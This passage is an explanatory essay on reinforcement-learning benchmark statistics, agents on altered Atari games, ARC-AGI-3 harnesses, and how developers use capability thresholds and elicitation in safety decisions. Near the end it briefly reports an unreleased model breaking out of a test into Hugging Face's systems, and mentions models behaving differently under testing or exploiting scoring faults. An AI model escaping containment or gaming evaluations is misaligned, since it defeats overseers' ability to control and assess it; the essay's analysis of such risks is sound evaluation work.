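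Applying these tools to the full-length benchmark weakened several accepted results. C51, a successor to DQN, was regarded as a large improvement, but its interval overlapped with that of a DQN trained with a newer optimiser. The optimality gap also ranked the agents differently from the median and IQM. Newer agents had generally improved on average but seemed to get worse on games where they were still below human level.

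### What the interquartile mean leaves out

The IQM gets its precision by dropping scores, including the lowest 32 of 130. An agent could therefore fail every run on six games, and its IQM would include none of those scores.

Whether this matters depends on why the scores are low. Dropping them would remove noise if they came from a few unlucky runs scattered over many games. But on Atari 100k, scores differ much more between games than between runs of the same game, so the IQM removes entire games, as *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* defends removing games from Atari comparisons, because a few trivial or nearly impossible ones can distort the results. It objects to dropping the worst runs on a single task, because DQN sometimes fails badly on easy tasks and leaving out those runs would be "simply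 ignoring its shortcomings". Jordan and colleagues prefer an average that includes the lowest scores when the aim is to find algorithms that work reliably on every problem.

IRIS, the agent introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, shows how much this can hide. The last row is calculated from IRIS's scores for each game.

| Atari 100k | SPR | IRIS |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62% | 105% |
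| Median | 40% | 29% |
| IQM | 34% | 50% |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 58% | 51% |
| Games above human level | 6 | 10 |
| Games below 10% of human level | 6 | 8 |

IRIS scores better than SPR on every aggregate except the median, but there are more games on which it barely learned anything. Even its optimality gap is better, because large gains on other games outweighed the losses. The failures are visible only in the individual scores or in a measure designed to capture them. Agarwal and colleagues suggest one such measure in their appendix, the average of the lowest quarter of runs, which covers exactly the low scores that the IQM discards.

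By 2023, the best agents on Atari 100k had an IQM of at least 100%. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which introduced one of them, BBF, notes that no agent had reached human level on all 26 games without far more than two hours of data. It also reports that the 29 other Atari games tested were significantly harder than these 26. Atari 100k leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Solaris and Skiing, but it includes Private Eye, where SPR and IRIS each scored about 0.1% of human level.

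### Five games in place of 57

Testing on more games leaves less of the budget for repeating runs on each game. *Atari-5* estimates that a single run on all 57 games costs roughly $11,000 to $36,000 for Rainbow and $31,000 to $110,000 for Agent57. Of 17 algorithms with full results on a public leaderboard, only one came from outside Google and DeepMind. *Atari-5* therefore looks for a few games that could stand in for the rest.

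The researchers collected published scores for 62 algorithms and tried every eligible combination of five games. For each combination, they fitted a formula that predicts an algorithm's median score over 57 games from a weighted sum of its five scores, using logarithms so that huge scores would not dominate. The best combination was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert. It accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the medians, with a typical error of about 10%. The seven games from the 2013 DQN paper accounted for only 76%, with a typical error of 39%.

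The formula was less accurate on a later paper. It underestimated the medians of all four algorithms, by 19% on average, and ranked two of them in the wrong order. Because the errors were all in the same direction, comparisons with Rainbow were off by only 7%.

Training an algorithm eleven times on each of five games takes about as much computing as training it once on each of 57, and the repeated runs give a researcher some idea of how much the result depends on luck. That may be the better choice for a laboratory that wants to know whether a change to its algorithm helps in general.

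But the five games predict the median, which can hide an agent's failures on particular games. *Atari-5* predicts a median of 2,091% for MuZero and 1,817% for Agent57, close to the true figures and in the right order. Those numbers don't show that MuZero failed six games that Agent57 passed. The same five scores predict results on many individual games well, but not on the hard-exploration games, where most algorithms score about the same as random play whatever their median. Algorithms that do well at Ms. Pac-Man or Frostbite even tend to score lower at Skiing. *Atari-5* advises researchers who care about hard exploration to test those games separately.

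### What researchers report now

Recent papers suggest that researchers have adopted the tools but hardly changed the number of runs. *CIG* (2026) calls the IQM with bootstrap intervals the "community accepted way" to report results, and uses five runs. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap on Atari 100k, all with intervals, along with performance profiles. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses ten runs per game, which is more than most, but none of these papers comes near 50.

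With so few runs, properly calculated intervals are often wide. *MHWA* (2026) reports an IQM of 88% from three runs on 14 games, with an interval from 74% to 103%, so the agent could be well below human level or slightly above it. On Atlantis, the agent's best run scored almost five times as much as its worst. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark outside Atari, measured how much extra runs narrow the interval. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and three runs were not enough to tell which method was best.

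In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) follow most of the recommendations. They retrained BBF under the same conditions as their own agent, with five runs of each, and published intervals, a performance profile and every game's score. Their agent had an IQM of 96%, compared with BBF's 84%, and scored higher on 15 of the 26 games.

Other papers still mix kinds of evidence. *NASDAQ* (2026) gives intervals for four agents, but copies DreamerV3's scores from an earlier paper and gives no intervals for them. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), the Atari scores summarise only the best quarter of the configurations tested. The paper discloses this in its table, but the scores reflect careful tuning and not what a typical user would get.

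Rankings can also still depend on which part of training is scored. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) averages scores from the last 10% of training over five runs. When scores from all of training were averaged instead, IQN and Rainbow swapped places.

The same arithmetic applies to the reinforcement learning that developers now use in the later stages of training language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to that work, starts from a typical spread between runs of about 5 percentage points. The number of runs needed for each version of a model is then roughly

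runs = 16 × (spread between runs / gain to detect)²

Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs of each version, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 100. The guide says that many published improvements are about that small, that almost nobody does a hundred runs, and that most of its writers' own 2-point gains had failed this standard too.

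## Trained agents on altered and unfamiliar games

The Atari agents described so far were tested on the same games they had trained on. Researchers changed the starting point or delayed the joystick, but the colours, mazes and opponents stayed the same. A high score therefore doesn't show whether an agent can play Pong or only the version it practised. When some researchers altered the games to test this, most agents did far worse, often even when the change made the game easier for people.

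### Easier games, lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) introduced HackAtari, a collection of over 200 altered versions of Atari games. They had no access to the games' source code, so their software overwrites values in the console's memory during play. In Pong, for example, it freezes the opponent's paddle whenever the ball heads towards the agent.

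Researchers tested six agents, including DQN and IMPALA, on up to 32 alterations of 17 games. Each agent had trained for 200 million frames on the original game, with sticky actions, and had not practiced on the altered one.

To check that the changes did not simply make the games harder, the researchers recruited 160 people online and used the results of 128. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes for a score, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. Average human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games in this comparison, but fell slightly on Bank Heist and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man.

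The table shows scores on the original game, then on the altered one.

| Game | Alteration | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent freezes as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
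| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Star Gunner | No mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

DQN outscored the human average on 14 of the 15 original games but on only two of the altered ones, Space Invaders and Star Gunner.

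The failures seem to have different causes. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can work out the ball's height by watching the paddle. Freezing the paddle removes that clue. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. The agents had learned to punch the monkeys, and they scored almost nothing when the monkeys were removed.

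Changing only a game's colours can make trained agents score worse than random play. When the researchers changed the colours in River Raid, all five agents they tested on it scored between 234 and 721, down from more than 11,000, while random play scored 1,476.

IMPALA handled the altered games best of the six agents. Its interquartile mean over those games, which ignores the lowest quarter of scores, stayed above the usual human reference score. But it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison and scored zero on four of them.

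The human comparison has some weaknesses. The people all played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning during it, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Beginners also had more room to improve. With only eight or nine people per game, the averages are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for altered Frostbite runs from 1,369 to 15,306. These weaknesses don't explain why the agents' scores collapsed, but they make the comparison with human intelligence in the paper's title less secure. In altered Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, DQN fell to about the level of a beginner.

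### Freeway with the traffic stopped

In Freeway, the player gets a point each time a chicken crosses the road. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back and holds it still for a few seconds. Blüml and colleagues tested four altered versions, and people played one of them.

| Version | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | 32 | 31 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 18 |
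| All cars black | 10 | 18 | 25 | 28 | 26 | 25 | |
| A random car stops | 16 | 22 | 21 | 22 | 16 | 24 | |
| All cars stopped | 0 | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| All cars stopped at the edge | 6 | 34 | 39 | 11 | 0 | 40 | |

With every car stopped, crossing the road is trivial. People doubled their score, while five of the six agents dropped to between 0 and 8. These five may have learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which a parked car never does, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

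In the last row, where the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, C51, PPO and M-DQN scored higher than on the original game, so stationary traffic alone doesn't make them fail. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 35 points in one version and 11 in the other. An agent that had learned to walk whenever the way is clear should do well in both. Someone who saw only IMPALA's 35 could easily have concluded that it understood the game.

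### Modes built into the original games

An earlier experiment used variations that came from the games' commercial designers, not from AI researchers. Many Atari games had several modes and difficulty levels, which players chose with switches on the console. ALE originally offered only the default settings. Machado and colleagues added the others in 2017 and called each combination of mode and difficulty a "flavor".

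In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018), Farebrother, Machado and Bowling trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default versions of four games, then tested it on nine other versions of those games without further training. The second column of scores below shows the results for five of those nine versions. Each score is an average of five training runs.

| Game and change | Default version | Changed version, no further training | Changed version, 100 million frames from scratch | Changed version, after the remedy |
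|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: faster, heavier traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| Freeway: cars vary their speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 32.8 | 32.2 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 5,027 | 4,105 |
| Breakout: hidden bricks | 72.5 | 43.4 | 55.2 | 96.1 |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 699 | 259 | 980 | 1,034 |

Some of these versions are harder, so a lower score does not always mean the agent failed to adapt. But in Freeway with heavier traffic, the trained DQN scored 0.2, while an agent that repeats one well-chosen action for the whole game scored 5.0.

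Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway networks at regular intervals during training. On two of the three changed versions, scores rose and then fell while the agent kept practising the default game. This pattern is the usual sign of overfitting, in this case to the default game.

Their remedy had two parts. The first was regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage a network from relying on narrow details. They used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, and a penalty on large connection weights. Regularisation alone helped only a little in Freeway with heavier traffic, where the score rose from 0.2 to 5.8, and in Breakout the score fell from 43 to 31.

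In the second part, the regularised network was trained for another 50 million frames on the changed version. It then beat a network trained on the changed version for all 100 million frames in six of the nine cases, though some of the margins were small. DQN had therefore learned something reusable from the default game, but needed more training before it could use what it had learned.

### Whether varied training closes the gap

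A fair objection to both experiments is that the agents trained on only one version of each game and were never rewarded for coping with others, while people come to the games with years of experience of balls, roads and obstacles in many forms. On this view, the results refute the claim that a trained agent has mastered the game in general, but they don't show that reinforcement learning can't produce an agent that has.

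The Atari evidence on varied training is encouraging but incomplete. *IMPALA* (2018) describes a single network that learned all 57 games at once and reached a median of 59.7% of the human reference, but it was tested on the same games it trained on. In *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents first trained on a range of Atari games and then practised changed modes of those games. The changed modes proved little different from the familiar ones, but we can't infer from this how the agents would have done without the extra practice.

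Farebrother and colleagues tried methods designed to help a network learn new tasks quickly, but got no positive results on the altered games. Agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels do better in some cases. In Boxing, changing the colour of the player's fighter cut ordinary PPO's score from 99 to −1, while a version given simplified object shapes fell only from 94 to 80. But that version scored zero in Freeway when the cars were stopped. The most direct way to answer the objection would be to train an agent on many altered versions of a game and then test it, without further practice, on alterations it had never met, but none of these studies did this.

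### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

Large language models have had much more varied training than any Atari agent, and researchers now test them on games they have never seen. The best-documented test is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning.

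The foundation's studio made 135 games. Twenty-five are public, and the rest are private, with 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly rely on different mechanics, so practising on the public set should help less.

The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needs:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

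If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A level's score can go slightly above 100%, but the score for a whole game is capped at 100%.

Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose that in a five-level game, a model matches the human action count on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, which earns it a quarter of the credit for that level, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15, or 47%, although it finished four of the five levels. The final score is the average over all games.

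This design avoids the worst problem with the Atari mean, because a brilliant result on one game can't make up for a failure on another. But "human level" again needs a careful reading, because a typical participant would score below 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation ranked the people who finished it by how few actions they used, and took the person at or just above the middle, such as the third of five, as the baseline. It left out people who did not finish the level. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten completed each one.

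### How supporting software changes the score

At launch, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no extra tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.5%.

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that passes it the game screens and determines what it can remember and which tools it can use. In early tests by the foundation, with a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying recorded human moves, much as the Brute replayed its best Atari games. For this reason, its official leaderboard excludes results on the public games.

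A harness can also help without containing any strategy for the games. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described letting GPT-5.6 keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense its history when it grew too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

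The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With a Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests and can condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives results for GPT-6 Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
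|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

More reasoning raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, where the model was already close to the maximum. The best run cost about $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness.

OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the adapter instead. That title goes too far, because the adapter only preserves reasoning that the model itself produced. The Standard score is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but anyone who had run only that test would have badly underestimated this model. The adapter score is a better guide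 to what it can do.

The gap remained in the results that the foundation released on December 4, 2026, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In nine months, the best score without an adapter rose from 0.5% to 81.2%. Smaller systems have improved too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an openly available model, one graphics processor and no internet access. It tests its guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. But its designer built it for this benchmark, so its score is not directly comparable with those of general-purpose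 models.

### What a high score on new games shows

These results are much stronger evidence of adaptability than an Atari score, because the models had not practised the games in the test, though they may have practised similar ones. An earlier benchmark in the series used numbers to stand for colours. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the correct colours although the prompt had not explained which number meant which colour, which suggests that its training included many such puzzles. Developers could also have generated many games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and trained on those, and the published scores can't rule this out. If they did, the results would show that varied training works for new games of the same kind, but would be weaker evidence that the models can handle unfamiliar problems in general.

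Results on practical work also suggest caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the model that had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

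## How danger thresholds use test scores

An inflated game score misleads readers about how far research has come. AI developers also use test scores to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards before they release it, or even before they finish training it. For those decisions, a score that is too low can do more damage than one that is too high. How developers should combine several scores depends on how the harm would come about.

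### From a test result to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), the most recent account of how the company makes such decisions, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment to staff, and external deployment to the public. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

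OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, the company must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and another on how well the safeguards work. A group of company leaders reviews both and recommends whether to deploy. Senior management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

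OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) writes that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the company's systems. A few weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify a new model.

OpenAI defines these thresholds by what a model can do, not by benchmark scores. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI can hardly test a model on every such system, so it uses tests that are easier to run as proxies. It decides in advance what score would suggest that a model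 may have reached a threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that a low score on some of these tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not establish one. Similarly, in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that cannot reach the first key cannot finish the level, but one that reaches the key may still get stuck in the next room. Relying on a low score assumes that the harm requires the skill being tested and that the testers got the model to do its best.

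When a model scores high, OpenAI looks for further evidence, including more expensive tests by outside organisations and attempts by human experts to draw out the capability. It then makes what it calls a holistic judgment, rather than relying on the test score alone.

### How developers treat an unclear result

When results were unclear, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as if it had crossed the threshold, "even in the absence of direct evidence" that it had. On August 7, 2026, it did something close to this with Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had a Critical level of ability. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

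OpenAI needed another three and a half weeks to reach a conclusion, which it published in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score left room for doubt because Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, and because the Critical threshold concerns flaws that are not yet known. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also led assessments on a well-defended browser and operating system, where Astra found unknown flaws and built working attacks.

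OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company concluded that Astra was Critical and released it two days later with stronger protections. This evidence is much closer to the threshold than the benchmark was, but it still needed some interpretation, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the published summary describes only a few.

Anthropic's approach has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy required a set of safeguards for each level of capability, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold, so a model just short of the threshold could need the stronger safeguards too.

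Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. For the risk that an AI system might sabotage the company using it, Anthropic expects a simple argument, such as showing that the system lacks the necessary abilities, to be enough while the danger is "merely plausible". "As risk becomes harder to rule out", the developer should add other evidence, such as monitoring, limits on the system's access, and tests of whether it tends to deceive people. An unclear result therefore raises the standard of evidence instead of triggering a fixed response.

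These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic lists its own plans separately and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations if its competitors do not.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its danger thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below them to give early warning. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level. The company judged that the model had not reached the level itself but that a successor might within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

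The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets them show that they comply. Developers who sign it define their own risk tiers, but they must add a safety margin for uncertainty and act if they can foresee that an acceptable risk will soon become unacceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary under the code. The severe harms it describes include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

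### Fixed tests and safety cases

If a developer announces in advance that a score of 50% on a fixed test will trigger stronger safeguards, outsiders can check whether it kept its word. But Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in October 2024 because they might miss new risks or trigger safeguards long before a model was dangerous. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

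The alternative to judging a model's abilities against a threshold alone is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use them. The developer has to show why harm remains unlikely given both the model's abilities and the safeguards around it, so that a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. A low test score may support one claim, and a monitoring system another.

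In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI systems develop complex new behaviour as they become more capable, which makes them hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft.

The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a sound risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would prefer third parties to judge. For now, its policy requires an outside review only when a model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the published report leaves out important information, or when a trust that helps govern the company requests one.

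### Steps, routes and repeated attempts

The thresholds also show why an average of test scores can be the wrong summary. A model meets OpenAI's Critical definition if it has either of two abilities, however badly it does at the other. But a complete attack takes a series of steps, and a model that fails at one of them may achieve nothing.

Suppose an operation has five steps, all of which must succeed, and the outcome of each is independent of the others. The chance of completing it is the product of the five chances:

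chance of completion = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Now suppose that there are five separate routes to the same harm, and any one of them is enough. The harm is avoided only if every route fails:

chance of some success = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

The table applies these formulas to invented numbers. The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out one score at each end.

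| | Chances of success (%) | Mean | Median | IQM | Chance of the harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps must succeed | 95, 95, 90, 90, 5 | 75% | 90% | 92% | 3.7% |
| Any one of five routes is enough | 2, 2, 2, 2, 60 | 13.6% | 2% | 2% | 63% |

All three averages greatly overstate the danger in the first row and understate it in the second. The median and IQM are the least accurate because they leave out the score that matters most, which is the score for the weakest step in the first row and for the strongest route in the second.

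Averages can also misrepresent how much a new model changes the risk. If the next model does the four easy steps perfectly but still has a 5% chance at the last, the mean rises from 75% to 81%, while the chance of completing the operation rises only from 3.7% to 5%. If the model instead improves only at the last step, from 5% to 50%, the mean rises to 84% and the chance of completing the operation rises to 37%.

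A person working with the original model can also supply the missing step. If they can do the fifth step reliably, the chance of completion is 73%. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon accounts for this, because it concerns what a well-funded team could achieve by using the model in place of one of the few specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Testing the model alone could miss this danger.

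An attacker might also be able to attempt the five-step operation many times. If each attempt has a 3.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.0366)^50, or about 84%.

A small test could easily miss a risk of this size. If testers tried the whole operation ten times, there would be a 69% chance that every attempt failed. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. To bring that upper limit down to 5%, testers would need about 60 independent attempts without a success.

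### Where independence fails

Real steps and attempts are rarely independent. How much this matters depends on the case, but the conclusions about the five-step and five-route examples hold either way. The chance of completing all five steps can't exceed 5%, the chance of completing the least likely step, however the steps are related. The chance that at least one of the five routes works must be between 60% and 68%. It is 60% if the other routes work only when the best one does, and 68% if no two ever work together.

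The 84% figure is much less reliable. The 5% success rate at the last step could mean that each attempt has a 5% chance of working on any target, or that the model always succeeds on 5% of targets and never on the rest. In the second case, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts on the same target succeeds is only about 5%, because trying again doesn't help against a target the model can't defeat. If the attacker picks a new target each time, the chance returns to about 84%.

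Testers can't distinguish between these possibilities from a single average, but they can if they repeat each task many times and report the results for each one.

Attempts can also affect each other. Defenders may notice the first attack and block the rest, while an attacker who learns from each failure does better over time. In some operations, an attacker can repeat a failed step. If the model in the example can try the fifth step 20 times without being caught, and each try is independent, its chance of completing that step rises from 5% to 64%, and its chance of completing the whole operation rises from 3.7% to 47%.

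Multiplying the separate scores could also overstate the danger if testers start the model from a clean position at every step. In a real operation, the model would continue from whatever state it had left behind, much as DQN had to continue from unfamiliar positions in a professional's game. A test of the complete operation avoids this problem, but it is expensive to repeat, and if the model always fails, testers can't tell from the result how close it came.

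### Why a low score needs more scrutiny

A reader of a research ranking who wants to know how well an algorithm usually performs needs the average score. Reporting the best of many attempts overstates usual performance, as it did for CURL on Atari. But someone trying to rule out a danger needs to know what a determined user could get out of the model. If that user could make fifty attempts and recognise a success, the best of the fifty is the relevant result.

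The best of many attempts is more useful to someone who can tell which one it is. An attack on a computer usually either works or doesn't, so the attacker quickly finds out which attempt worked. Someone who receives fifty sets of instructions and can't tell which is correct gains much less from the best one, so the average score may be a better guide in that case.

A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers put too little effort into elicitation, which is getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, computing power and repeated attempts. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses shows how much elicitation can matter.

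In *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the commitments that developers' policies share. The EU's code of practice calls for testing that matches what realistic attackers could do.

Testers still have to decide when to stop. Anthropic's original policy set the limit at 1% of the computing used for the model, along with a sixfold safety buffer. In 2024, the company replaced both with a requirement that testers match the effort expected from potential attackers and informally estimate how much further research would improve the results. It said the science of testing was not mature enough to determine exactly how large a buffer should be. The new requirement more directly addresses what attackers could achieve,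 but it is harder for outsiders to check. Even with more effort, testers can't completely rule out that a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

Underestimating a model has already had consequences. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring system on the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

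The cost of each kind of error determines how much doubt a developer should accept. Suppose that safeguards cost *C*, that a dangerous model without them would cause a loss of *L*, and that the safeguards would prevent the loss. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the safeguards are worth having when

*p* × *L* > *C*

If the loss would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, they are justified once *p* exceeds 2%, so a developer should not wait for proof that a model is dangerous. Real safeguards only partly work, which raises this figure, but it stays well below certainty as long as the possible harm is much larger than the cost of preventing it.

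False alarms cause problems too. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, and the company warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. If a developer treats every unclear result as dangerous, the delays and restrictions add up, and staff may start looking for reasons to dismiss the next warning. Better elicitation also helps avoid false alarms, because it makes a low score more convincing.

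High scores also need checking, because a model may have seen the answers in training or exploited a fault in the scoring program instead of solving the task. Testers can often find this out by examining the successful attempts, as the experts did with Astra's working attacks. Finding out why a model failed is usually harder, because testers have to imagine a better attempt.

### The case for one number

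Despite these problems, there is a serious argument for summarising a language model with a single score, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects seem unrelated. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed the scores of dozens of publicly available models on standard tests. One underlying dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation between models, and three together accounted for about 97%.

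The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI launched in 2025, makes use of this pattern. It borrows a method from the design of school examinations, where different students may sit different papers. Each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

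A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score is 88% if α(*C* − *D*) is 2 and 12% if it is −2. Epoch fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using published results from dozens of benchmarks. It can then compare an old model with a new one even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as a chain of other models with shared benchmarks connects them.

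If every model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, that benchmark no longer helps to rank the best models, and including it in a plain average would push their scores together. The index, unlike a plain average, accounts for how easy the benchmark was. It also relies less on any one test, so a mistake in a single benchmark distorts the result less. A sudden rise in the index would be a good reason for a developer to repeat its dangerous-capability evaluations, even if it would not show what those evaluations would find.

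One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on an overall measure of this kind. The company would regard AI research as dramatically accelerated if it saw or expected two years of normal progress in "aggregate capabilities" in a single year, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind a model by 9, an accelerated year would multiply them by 81. A single number suits this threshold because it concerns the overall pace of progress, though Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

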